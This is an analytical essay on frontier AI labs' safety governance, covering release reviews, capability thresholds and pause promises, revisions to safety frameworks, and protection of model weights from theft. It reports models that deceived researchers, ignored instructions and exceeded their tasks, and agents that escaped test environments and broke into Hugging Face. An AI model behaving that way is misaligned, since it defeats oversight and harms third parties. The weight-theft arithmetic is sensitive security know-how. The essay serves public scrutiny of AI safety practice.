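Staff who raise concerns can still lose their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The company said they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers said the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to speak up. Both statements could be true. A company has good reason to protect its secrets, but employees unsure which disclosures it will punish may also keep quiet about safety problems.

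### The rush to launch GPT-4o

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush their tests of GPT-4o under the new process so that the company could launch it in May. Staff had done the tests for catastrophic risks in a single week, and the company had sent out invitations to the launch party before testing began. One person told the newspaper that they had basically failed at the process.

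OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team told the *Post* that the tests had been sufficient, but that the company was rethinking how it did them. The two sides largely agree about the timetable, but not about whether a week was enough.

The rush probably didn't let through a model that the framework would have blocked. OpenAI's system card, published that August, rated GPT-4o's ability to persuade people as a medium risk and the other catastrophic risks as low, so the framework permitted its release. But managers were planning the launch party before they knew the test results, which suggests that they had treated the release as settled. If the tests had gone badly, the Safety Advisory Group would have had to ask them to cancel the launch.

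### Launches that OpenAI delayed or cancelled

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a review body has stopped a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that his committee could ask for a delay until OpenAI had dealt with a risk. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Neither Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer nor any of Google DeepMind's councils is publicly known to have vetoed a launch.

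OpenAI has delayed several models for safety reasons, but none of these cases clearly shows a review body overruling the company's leaders. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model whose weights the company planned to publish, saying it needed more safety tests. Safety was probably not the only reason for the wait, because he had already postponed the model in June, when he hinted at something "unexpected and quite amazing", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Before releasing the model in August, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even this version fell short of the company's "High" threshold.

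OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026). No internal committee at OpenAI is known to have had such detailed control over a release.

That August, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model's hacking abilities were "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework. The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

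Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release and confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. By then the company had trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity, and planned to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers at first. This is good evidence that the framework can slow a launch and change its terms.

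In September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). These faults were serious because people expected the model to work with much less human help than its predecessor.

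This is the clearest public case of a frontier developer giving up a planned launch because of its own safety tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on tests for misalignment. Jain did not cite a capability threshold, and the role of the Safety Advisory Group or Kolter's committee is not publicly clear.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, Jasper Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private business should not be responsible for deciding whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. His objection applies to every body in this comparison, from Google's reviewers to Kolter's committee. Even if their judgement is good, the company appoints them and can change their powers.

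### Models used only inside the company

The older reviews mostly came before a product release or research publication. A developer could use a model internally for months without triggering a review, although DeepMind's committee did review research projects. Anthropic's 2023 policy went further, requiring safeguards that also covered misuse by the company's own staff.

Developers have since extended their reviews to the internal use of models. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also applies to agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) used only internally, if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that might greatly speed up AI research. Companies have also acted on such concerns. Anthropic ran a 24-hour check of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI paused some internal work in August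 2026.

But internal use can have weaker protections than a public product. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. If that is right, the company already had adequate safeguards for customers' use of its models but had not applied them to its own experiment. A review held only before a public launch would have come too late to prevent the damage.

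### Verdict: made formal and extended

Reviewing a model before release was an established practice by September 2023, and the Deployment Safety Board already had a capability trigger. The newer frameworks formalized this practice by publishing the triggers and naming who decides. Developers also extended reviews to some internal uses, and OpenAI gave a committee of directors the power to delay a launch without the chief executive's agreement. Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its policy is the most likely of these measures to be new, since no earlier channel for breaches of a published AI safety policy is publicly known.

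The new bodies are not clearly more independent than the old ones. Google's reviewers and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group both gave advice that executives could reject, and Anthropic gave the decision to two executives. OpenAI's committee of directors has the strongest formal power, but it keeps its use of that power secret. OpenAI gave up an important launch for safety reasons when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but this does not show that anyone could have stopped the release if OpenAI's leaders had wanted to go ahead.

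## Capability thresholds and promises to pause

Before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside the company knew which test results would lead to that decision. A developer that makes an if-then commitment tries to settle this in advance by saying which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards or a pause. Of all the practices in the scaling policies, this one is the most likely to have been new.

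### Earlier promises and proposals

In its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, OpenAI worried that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) would leave too little time for safety. It promised that if another project with good values and a concern for safety came close to building such a system first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

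Unlike a capability threshold, the clause depended on a competitor's progress, so OpenAI's own models could not trigger it, however dangerous they became. The company also didn't say who would estimate the competitor's chances or judge its values, and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

A proposal much closer to the scaling policies, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, appeared in May 2023. Toby Shevlane wrote it with 20 co-authors, including staff from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center. They wanted developers to test whether a model had dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping people acquire weapons, and whether it was inclined to use them harmfully. Developers would then use the results to decide how to train and release models. For instance, a worrying result from a smaller model might lead a developer to delay training a larger one.

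These recommendations did not commit any company to anything. According to Microsoft, its joint safety board with OpenAI already used capability thresholds, but these were private and triggered only a review, with no published rule about what had to follow. The main parts of an if-then commitment therefore existed separately by the summer of 2023, and Anthropic then combined them in a public promise about its own models.

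### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic separated the risks of using a model from the risks of having one. Even if the company never sold a dangerous model, someone might steal it, or it might escape during internal use. Anthropic therefore required one set of protections before it trained a model at a given AI Safety Level and another before anyone used it. For the same reason, its promise to pause covered training, while most earlier safety decisions had concerned release.

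A model belonged at ASL-3 if it had the relevant dangerous abilities, or could gain them through further work costing less than 1% of what its training had cost. Training the model to refuse harmful requests did not change its level, because someone who stole the model could probably undo that training within the same budget.

Anthropic defined one of its two thresholds much more precisely than the other. A model reached the threshold for copying itself if it succeeded at 50% of a listed set of tasks. The weapons threshold required a model to "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic was still developing the tests with outside experts. Anthropic acknowledged that experts disagreed about how attacks with such weapons would happen.

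The company wrote that following this scheme implied a commitment to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep access to the models they already used. It also set out how it would respond to a worrying test result.

| Situation | Anthropic's promised response |
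|---|---|
| A model triggers a test and the next level's protections are ready | Activate them before training continues |
| A model triggers a test and the protections are not ready | Pause training and analyse the risk |
| The analysis shows that the test was too cautious | Write new tests and update the policy before training continues |
| The analysis shows that the model is close to the next level | Keep training paused until the company has defined that level and put its protections in place |
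| The model has already passed the next level | Lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them |
| A model on sale proves more capable than earlier tests suggested | Stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for serious risks |

The third response was the easiest way out of a pause, because the company that wanted to continue training would also decide whether its own test had been too strict. But the company had to publish the change and get its board's approval.

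### The testing schedule and the safety buffer

A model can become much more capable between two tests. Anthropic's tests were due only after each fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, so the company designed them to trigger well before a model became dangerous. It aimed for a safety buffer in which effective compute would have to grow about sixfold between the warning and the danger.

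Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the warning test triggers at 100. Anthropic tests the model at 90 units and finds nothing. If it then waits for the full fourfold increase, it tests again at 360 units, and the model triggers the warning. The model is still short of 600, so the company can pause in time.

In the worst case, the model is tested at 99 units and falls just short of the warning point. The next test comes at 396 units, four times as many, and the model would become dangerous at only about 1.5 times that level. With a threefold buffer and the same warning point, the danger would begin at 300 units, so the test at 396 would come too late. The buffer therefore has to be larger than the interval between tests, and the excess gives the company time to run the tests while training continues.

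Anthropic could choose when to test its models, but nobody knew how much more capable a model would have to be before it posed a real risk. If the danger in this example began at 350 units, the test at 360 would come too late.

Models can also improve without a new training run. If someone found a better way to use the 396-unit model that helped as much as doubling its compute, it would perform like a 792-unit model. The three-month tests could detect such an improvement only after it had happened. Anthropic called the design of such tests a "nascent area of research" and did not expect its first set to be comprehensive.

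### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind defined danger

OpenAI's framework of December 2023 used a scorecard to rate each model in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, the model's ability to act on its own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI scored each category before and after safeguards, and the worst category set the overall result. Besides limiting deployment, OpenAI promised not to develop a model further if it still scored "critical" after safeguards.

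Anthropic and OpenAI handled safeguards differently. Anthropic based its levels on what a model could do if someone removed its safety training, and listed the protections each level required. OpenAI could bring a model under its limits with any safeguards that lowered the model's post-safeguard score. This let OpenAI use whatever worked best, but made its promise harder to check, because outsiders had to trust the company's estimate of how well its safeguards worked. For protection against theft, OpenAI used the score before safeguards, which makes sense because a thief could remove many of them.

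In May 2024, Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The levels covered autonomy, biology, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. One of the research levels described a model that could speed up a leading laboratory's progress on algorithms threefold.

Google DeepMind also planned early-warning tests to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. If the safeguards were not ready by then, the company would either pause development or deployment or take additional steps, such as running more precise tests, so a pause was not required. It planned to implement the framework by early 2025.

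Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had now all said publicly that some abilities would require stronger protection, before building models that had those abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI made firmer promises to stop than Google DeepMind did.

### Exceptions for what competitors do

A promise to pause is hardest to keep when competitors continue development, and Anthropic anticipated this in 2023. When it measured how much danger a model added, it left other companies' language models out of the comparison. Otherwise, each company could have used the others' dangerous models to justify its own, in what Anthropic called a "race to the bottom".

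Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, where AI could help in the defence. Anthropic promised that even then it would consult governments and explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

In October 2024 Anthropic added a much wider exception that an ordinary competitor could trigger, where the earlier one had required something like a rogue state. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

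Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April, OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

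There is a reasonable case for such exceptions. If criminals can already get the same help from another company's model, a developer that holds back gives up customers and influence while protecting hardly anyone. But this is true only if the two models are about equally dangerous and equally easy to obtain. The developer that wants to launch is also the one making that comparison.

One company's use of an exception can also give another company grounds to use its own. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to just above those of a careless competitor, and a third company could then cite OpenAI to justify lowering its own. Each would remain a little more careful than the company it cited, but protection across the industry would fall. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could prevent this if the company applied it strictly.

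### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

In version 3.0 of its scaling policy, dated 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own whenever it could not meet the requirements for a more capable model. It also separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved many of the most demanding protections to the second list.

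The first of Anthropic's three reasons was that the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and those results were also ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

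Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but this had mostly not happened. It thought that ambiguous test results made a weak case for action, and that American politics had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth.

The third reason was that a company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. Anthropic had found the ASL-3 protections feasible at a reasonable cost. But it cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

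Anthropic said it could have solved the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. This is a point in its favour, because quietly weakening the definitions would have been harder to criticise than changing the policy openly. But in the announcement, Anthropic did not discuss the other obvious option, which was to keep its promise and pause if it could not meet the requirements.

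In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is much harder to meet than the one in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which required the company to pause if its own protections were not ready.

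Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, also said that hard commitments put pressure on a company to declare that its models lack a dangerous capability, because admitting the capability could force it to stop. Ambiguous tests make this worse, since staff can usually find some reason to think that a model lacks the capability. Hard commitments could therefore make the company's risk assessments less honest.

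The argument is plausible, but the rewriting didn't remove the pressure. Nine months later, METR and Anthropic still disagreed about whether the company's models might have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Loosening what a company must do after admitting a dangerous capability makes the admission easier, but it also means the admission protects people less.

### Was it a broken promise?

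Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its promise. The company had benefited from its reputation for caution, and Amodei acknowledges in his essay that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. A promise to stop is also worth little if a company withdraws it once it might realistically have to stop.

The 2023 policy partly supports each side. Anthropic had said from the beginning that the document would change and had described the process, which allowed the board to approve a different version. Anthropic also changed the rule before any model was publicly known to have required a pause, which is better than ignoring the rule once it applied.

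In 2023, Anthropic said it expected most updates to its scaling policy to be incremental, and the only substantial loosening it envisaged was for an extreme emergency. When it loosened the policy in February 2026, its reasons were ambiguous tests, slow governments and requirements too hard for one company to meet. Those difficulties are serious, but they are not the emergency it had described. If anything, the pause was meant for when the company could build a model but could not yet protect it.

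Anthropic had also promised to define the ASL-4 tests before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, but in February 2026 it described its higher levels as "largely undefined". Even if later versions of its policy changed that promise, the original plan to always define the next level in advance did not work.

The critics are therefore right about the substance of the promise, although Anthropic announced the change openly and had never promised to keep the policy unchanged. The awkward lesson for other companies is that a developer gets more criticism for withdrawing a firm written promise than for never making one.

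### How much the frameworks have weakened

In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute examined whether developers tell readers what they change in their safety frameworks. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and each company's explanation of its revisions. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

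A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose or what the consequences would be. Replacing "must" with "may", for example, counted as a weakening. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

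Companies had published explanations for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Readers could not clearly identify 64% of these changes from the explanations. For 34% of the changes, the company mentioned the commitment or the general kind of change but not its direction or substance. For another 30%, it mentioned nothing relevant. The remaining four revisions came from xAI, which had published no explanation for any of them.

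Zhu also found that 75% of the traced material changes weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of non-binding recommendations. The results for the first three developers follow.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Changes not clearly disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
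| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |

The 75% figure leaves out the 173 new commitments that Zhu counted across all twelve revisions. With those included, slightly less than half of all material changes weakened the frameworks. The study also counts every change equally, so removing a promise to pause counts the same as removing a minor reporting duty. The study is good evidence that developers loosened many existing commitments, but it can't show how much less safe the frameworks became overall.

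Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research is an example of a weakened commitment. An earlier version described a model that would substantially accelerate progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The later version referred only to "historical rates" and gave no number. The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, which would probably have led readers to expect a more precise threshold.

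Companies disclosed weakenings less often than strengthenings. Readers could not clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Zhu does not conclude that anyone hid the weakenings on purpose, since the people who write announcements may be more enthusiastic about additions.

Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy of its scaling policy showing every edit, but it did not do so for version 3.0, the largest revision. It explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, but it did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes. One of the unmentioned changes removed a commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

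The coding is the weakest part of the study. A Claude model made the first pass through the 710 entries, and Zhu then settled the doubtful cases. No second person coded the documents independently, and the models that checked the results were also Claude models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study.

Two of those models each coded a sample of 50 entries. Their coding largely matched Zhu's on which commitments had become weaker, but much less on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. They classed 52% and 55% of the changes in the sample as not clearly disclosed, compared with Zhu's 58%. The finding that most of the traced changes weakened commitments is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 64%.

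### Rules and fresh decisions in 2026

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 because of a capability threshold, the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

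OpenAI had written almost the same definition in December 2023. Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI must protect a Critical model during development, even one it never plans to release. The pause therefore covered internal work. Axios reported that the framework required the slowdown. The company also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Astra later became the first model that OpenAI classified as Critical.

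This is the clearest public example of an if-then commitment working as intended. The company described the danger years before it had a dangerous model, and it acted on the evidence before it was certain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. GPT-2 is a partial exception, because OpenAI limited its release but not its development.

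OpenAI paused only work that did not meet the new controls, and it decided both what the controls should be and which work met them. It had another strong reason to be careful, because by Constantin's count the company's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the previous three weeks, including in the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI soon slowed other work too. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It wanted to strengthen its test environments and gather more evidence from smaller runs that the models behaved as intended.

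OpenAI attributed this wider slowdown to the break-in and to the early evidence about Astra. It did not cite a rule that required the slowdown, and wrote that it needed an approach beyond its current framework. The threshold therefore contributed to the decision, but OpenAI's leaders chose how long to pause and which training to stop. The new precautions delayed the company's research, and it estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it monitored.

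OpenAI then began to turn these decisions into general rules. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and said that the company was working on a framework to codify this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, said that models would stay in isolated environments during research, undergo alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and have further safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release.

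The November framework largely followed from decisions OpenAI made after the summer's incidents. The company had already introduced stronger isolation and wider monitoring by August, and it presented the new material as going beyond the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI also proposed thresholds that several developers would share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, developers would have to show at each successive threshold that their safeguards were adequate. The first check would concern how well people could monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify exactly where the threshold would lie or how a developer would pass. It argued that a company holding back alone can fall behind its competitors, a difficulty Anthropic had also cited in February.

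On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future AI, and that it had delayed its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The aim was to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

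These measures did not come from Anthropic's scaling policy. Amodei described the company's actions as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he was proposing, which Anthropic hoped "to formalize over time". Version 3.4 of the policy, which had taken effect in July, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. The company may have drawn on risk assessments carried out under the policy, but it did not present the delay or the waiting period as requirements of the policy.

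Unlike a capability threshold, the waiting period applies to every new frontier model, whatever the tests show, so nobody has to agree on how dangerous the model is. This avoids the ambiguity that caused problems for Anthropic's earlier policy. But two weeks is a short time to learn much about a model, and Amodei himself suggested that the law might require 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

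Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, so these decisions offer some support for its claim that it could remain careful without a fixed rule. They are weaker evidence of what it will do under greater pressure. A company can end a voluntary pause at any time without showing that anything has become safer.

### Verdict: new, and since loosened

The first known public promise by a developer to stop training its own models at a stated level of danger came in September 2023. OpenAI's Charter had earlier included a conditional promise, but the condition did not involve testing OpenAI's own models. The paper by Shevlane and his co-authors described tests without any promise attached, and crossing the thresholds that Microsoft and OpenAI shared triggered only a review.

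The scheduled tests and written thresholds have lasted better than the promise to pause. Anthropic's original promise lasted 29 months and never led to a publicly known pause. OpenAI's rule for Critical models interrupted work on Astra in August 2026, which shows that such commitments can matter. But most of the later restraint that year came from new decisions by company leaders, who could reverse them.

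## Protecting model weights from theft

A developer can limit a launch, filter its model's answers or pause training, but these measures work only while nobody else has a copy of the weights. A thief can run the model on other computers, where the developer can't read the conversations, block an answer or close an account. The thief can also undo the model's safety training.

Stealing a model is far cheaper than building one. RAND's study of weight security (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the pieces of words a model processes). A thief would also need to know the model's architecture (the structure of its network), but might be able to infer it from the weights.

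### What developers said before September 2023

OpenAI had kept GPT-3's weights private since 2020, but developers said little publicly about how they protected model weights. The subject got more attention in March 2023, when the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared with approved researchers, spread online. RAND counts one, or arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing LLaMA and a later model from the French company Mistral. Stronger security on Meta's own servers might not have prevented the LLaMA leak, since outsiders already had copies. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Meta has committed to letting only staff "whose job function requires" it use its unreleased frontier weights.

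In July 2023, two months before its scaling policy, Anthropic published *Frontier Model Security*, a set of recommendations for the whole industry. The main one was two-party control, under which no employee has standing access to the most important systems. Anyone who needs access must give a coworker a business reason and gets access only for a limited time. Anthropic noted that large technology companies already worked this way. It also recommended existing government and industry standards for writing software securely. Anthropic said it was still putting these measures in place, so the post is better evidence of what it intended before the policy than of what it had done.

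### Ordinary security and the ASL-3 standard

Many of the measures that protect model weights would protect any company's secrets. Staff log in with physical security keys, laptops run only approved software, and security teams watch for intruders. Other measures make sense only for guarding a very large and valuable file.

Anthropic introduced new security controls when it first applied ASL-3 in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 of them, many based on other companies' established practices. The company put access to the weights under two-party control and set traps to detect intruders. Its plans from October 2024 had included fake model weights as bait. The control it considered most unusual was a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights.

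The standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists these attackers as politically motivated hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that attack many targets at once with familiar methods. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten other groups that have the resources of a state.

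Anthropic left these attackers out because it reasoned that a model at this level should not make them much more dangerous. A state with its own weapons scientists has little need for help that would matter to a novice. This is a sensible way to decide how much security a model needs, but it covers only the thief's own use of the model. A state that stole the weights could also pass them on or fail to guard them.

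Anthropic had expected the ASL-3 standard to require 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. When it applied the standard, the share was 5.2%.

### The insiders the standard leaves out

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic made what it called a minor revision to a footnote about insiders. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

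Anthropic's term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it is defined by access, not skill. It includes anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, even an engineer who knows nothing about hacking. The standard therefore leaves out the employees best placed to steal the weights, while covering those who would first have to get into those systems.

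Anthropic still used two-party control and other measures against the people it had excluded from the requirement, so the revision changed its commitments more than its practices. But the timing makes it look as if the company lowered the requirement to fit the protections it had ready. Karnofsky recalled that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection against even technically skilled employees with authorised access, which he considered unrealistic in the time available.

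The footnote also led to a dispute about the companies that run Claude in their data centres. Oliver Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could order their staff to copy the weights from machines the companies physically controlled. Since Anthropic had promised protection against corporate spies, he thought it was probably breaking its policy.

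Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections wherever it deployed its models and had made no exceptions for cloud providers. Karnofsky said that the May revision had put Habryka's scenario out of scope. Habryka objected that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic would call another company's executives "insiders". Karnofsky wasn't persuaded, but said he would push for clearer wording.

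Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would attempt such a theft within a year, and did not think Anthropic had been especially reckless. The more serious problem is that six months after Anthropic said it met the standard, informed readers could not agree on whom the standard covered.

### How a limit on outgoing data slows a theft

Limiting the rate at which data can leave slows the theft of weights because the files are large. The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by that rate. RAND wrote in 2024 that the weights of frontier models took up terabytes. Anthropic publishes neither the size of its models nor its limits, so the figures below are only illustrative and assume a file of 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes.

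| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the whole file |
|---|---|
| 1,000 megabytes per second | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days |
| 0.1 megabytes per second | 231 days |

Limiting how fast data can leave the network slows a theft of model weights, but this helps only if someone notices the theft in time. If the security team needs up to a week to spot and stop an unusual flow of data, the limit would have to be below about 3.3 megabytes per second to prevent a thief from copying 2 terabytes of weights first.

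A thief could also shrink the file by rounding the weights. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 would reduce 2 terabytes to half a terabyte, usually with some loss of quality. At 1 megabyte per second, the theft would then take about 6 days instead of 23.

The developer can't lower the limit as far as it likes, because customers need to receive the model's answers. A service that sends out a million words per second needs roughly 6 megabytes per second. If a thief could use an allowance of that size, they could copy the full file in about four days.

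This trade-off may help explain why the experts RAND consulted disagreed so strongly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Anthropic called its own limits preliminary. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, it said it expected them to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal the weights undetected, which implies that they weren't yet low enough in May 2025. Setting the limits had already helped Anthropic in another way, by forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

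### Did the policy improve security?

In February 2026 Karnofsky gave the scaling policy less credit for security than for Anthropic's filters. He thought the policy had prompted a concerted effort across the company, and he welcomed the resulting growth in security capacity. The policy had also directed much of that effort towards protecting the weights, especially by limiting outgoing data. He considered the limits a reasonable bet but worried that Anthropic had neglected the many small, unglamorous improvements that protect against all kinds of attack.

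Karnofsky also thought that Anthropic would probably have met the standard without limiting outgoing data, if the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. If he is right, those limits, the policy's most distinctive effect on security, went beyond what the revised policy required. Karnofsky had helped promote the emphasis on weights, so he is partly criticizing his own advice, which makes the criticism more credible.

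Anthropic's later plans fit his account. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap includes a broad programme of security improvements, due by July 2027, on the reasoning that security depends on the weakest link. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed part of its research on extreme security by four and a half months so that staff could work on this programme first. It would have had less reason to do that if it thought its basic security was already strong.

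### RAND's five levels

RAND's study gives a way to compare these measures with different attackers' capabilities. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels (SLs), each including the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | More than one proof of identity at login |
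| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights stored only on servers, never on personal devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights kept on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers |

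The experts largely agreed about the two lowest security levels but much less about the highest, SL5. Some thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and Anthropic cited this finding when it rewrote its policy. SL5 is difficult because it depends on keeping the weights away from outside networks, while customers reach commercial models over the internet.

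ASL-3 is closest to SL3, but SL3 covers insiders more fully. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk and that developers should put considerable effort into stopping them. No developer publishes enough for outsiders to place it on the SL scale with confidence. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have begun work on SL4.

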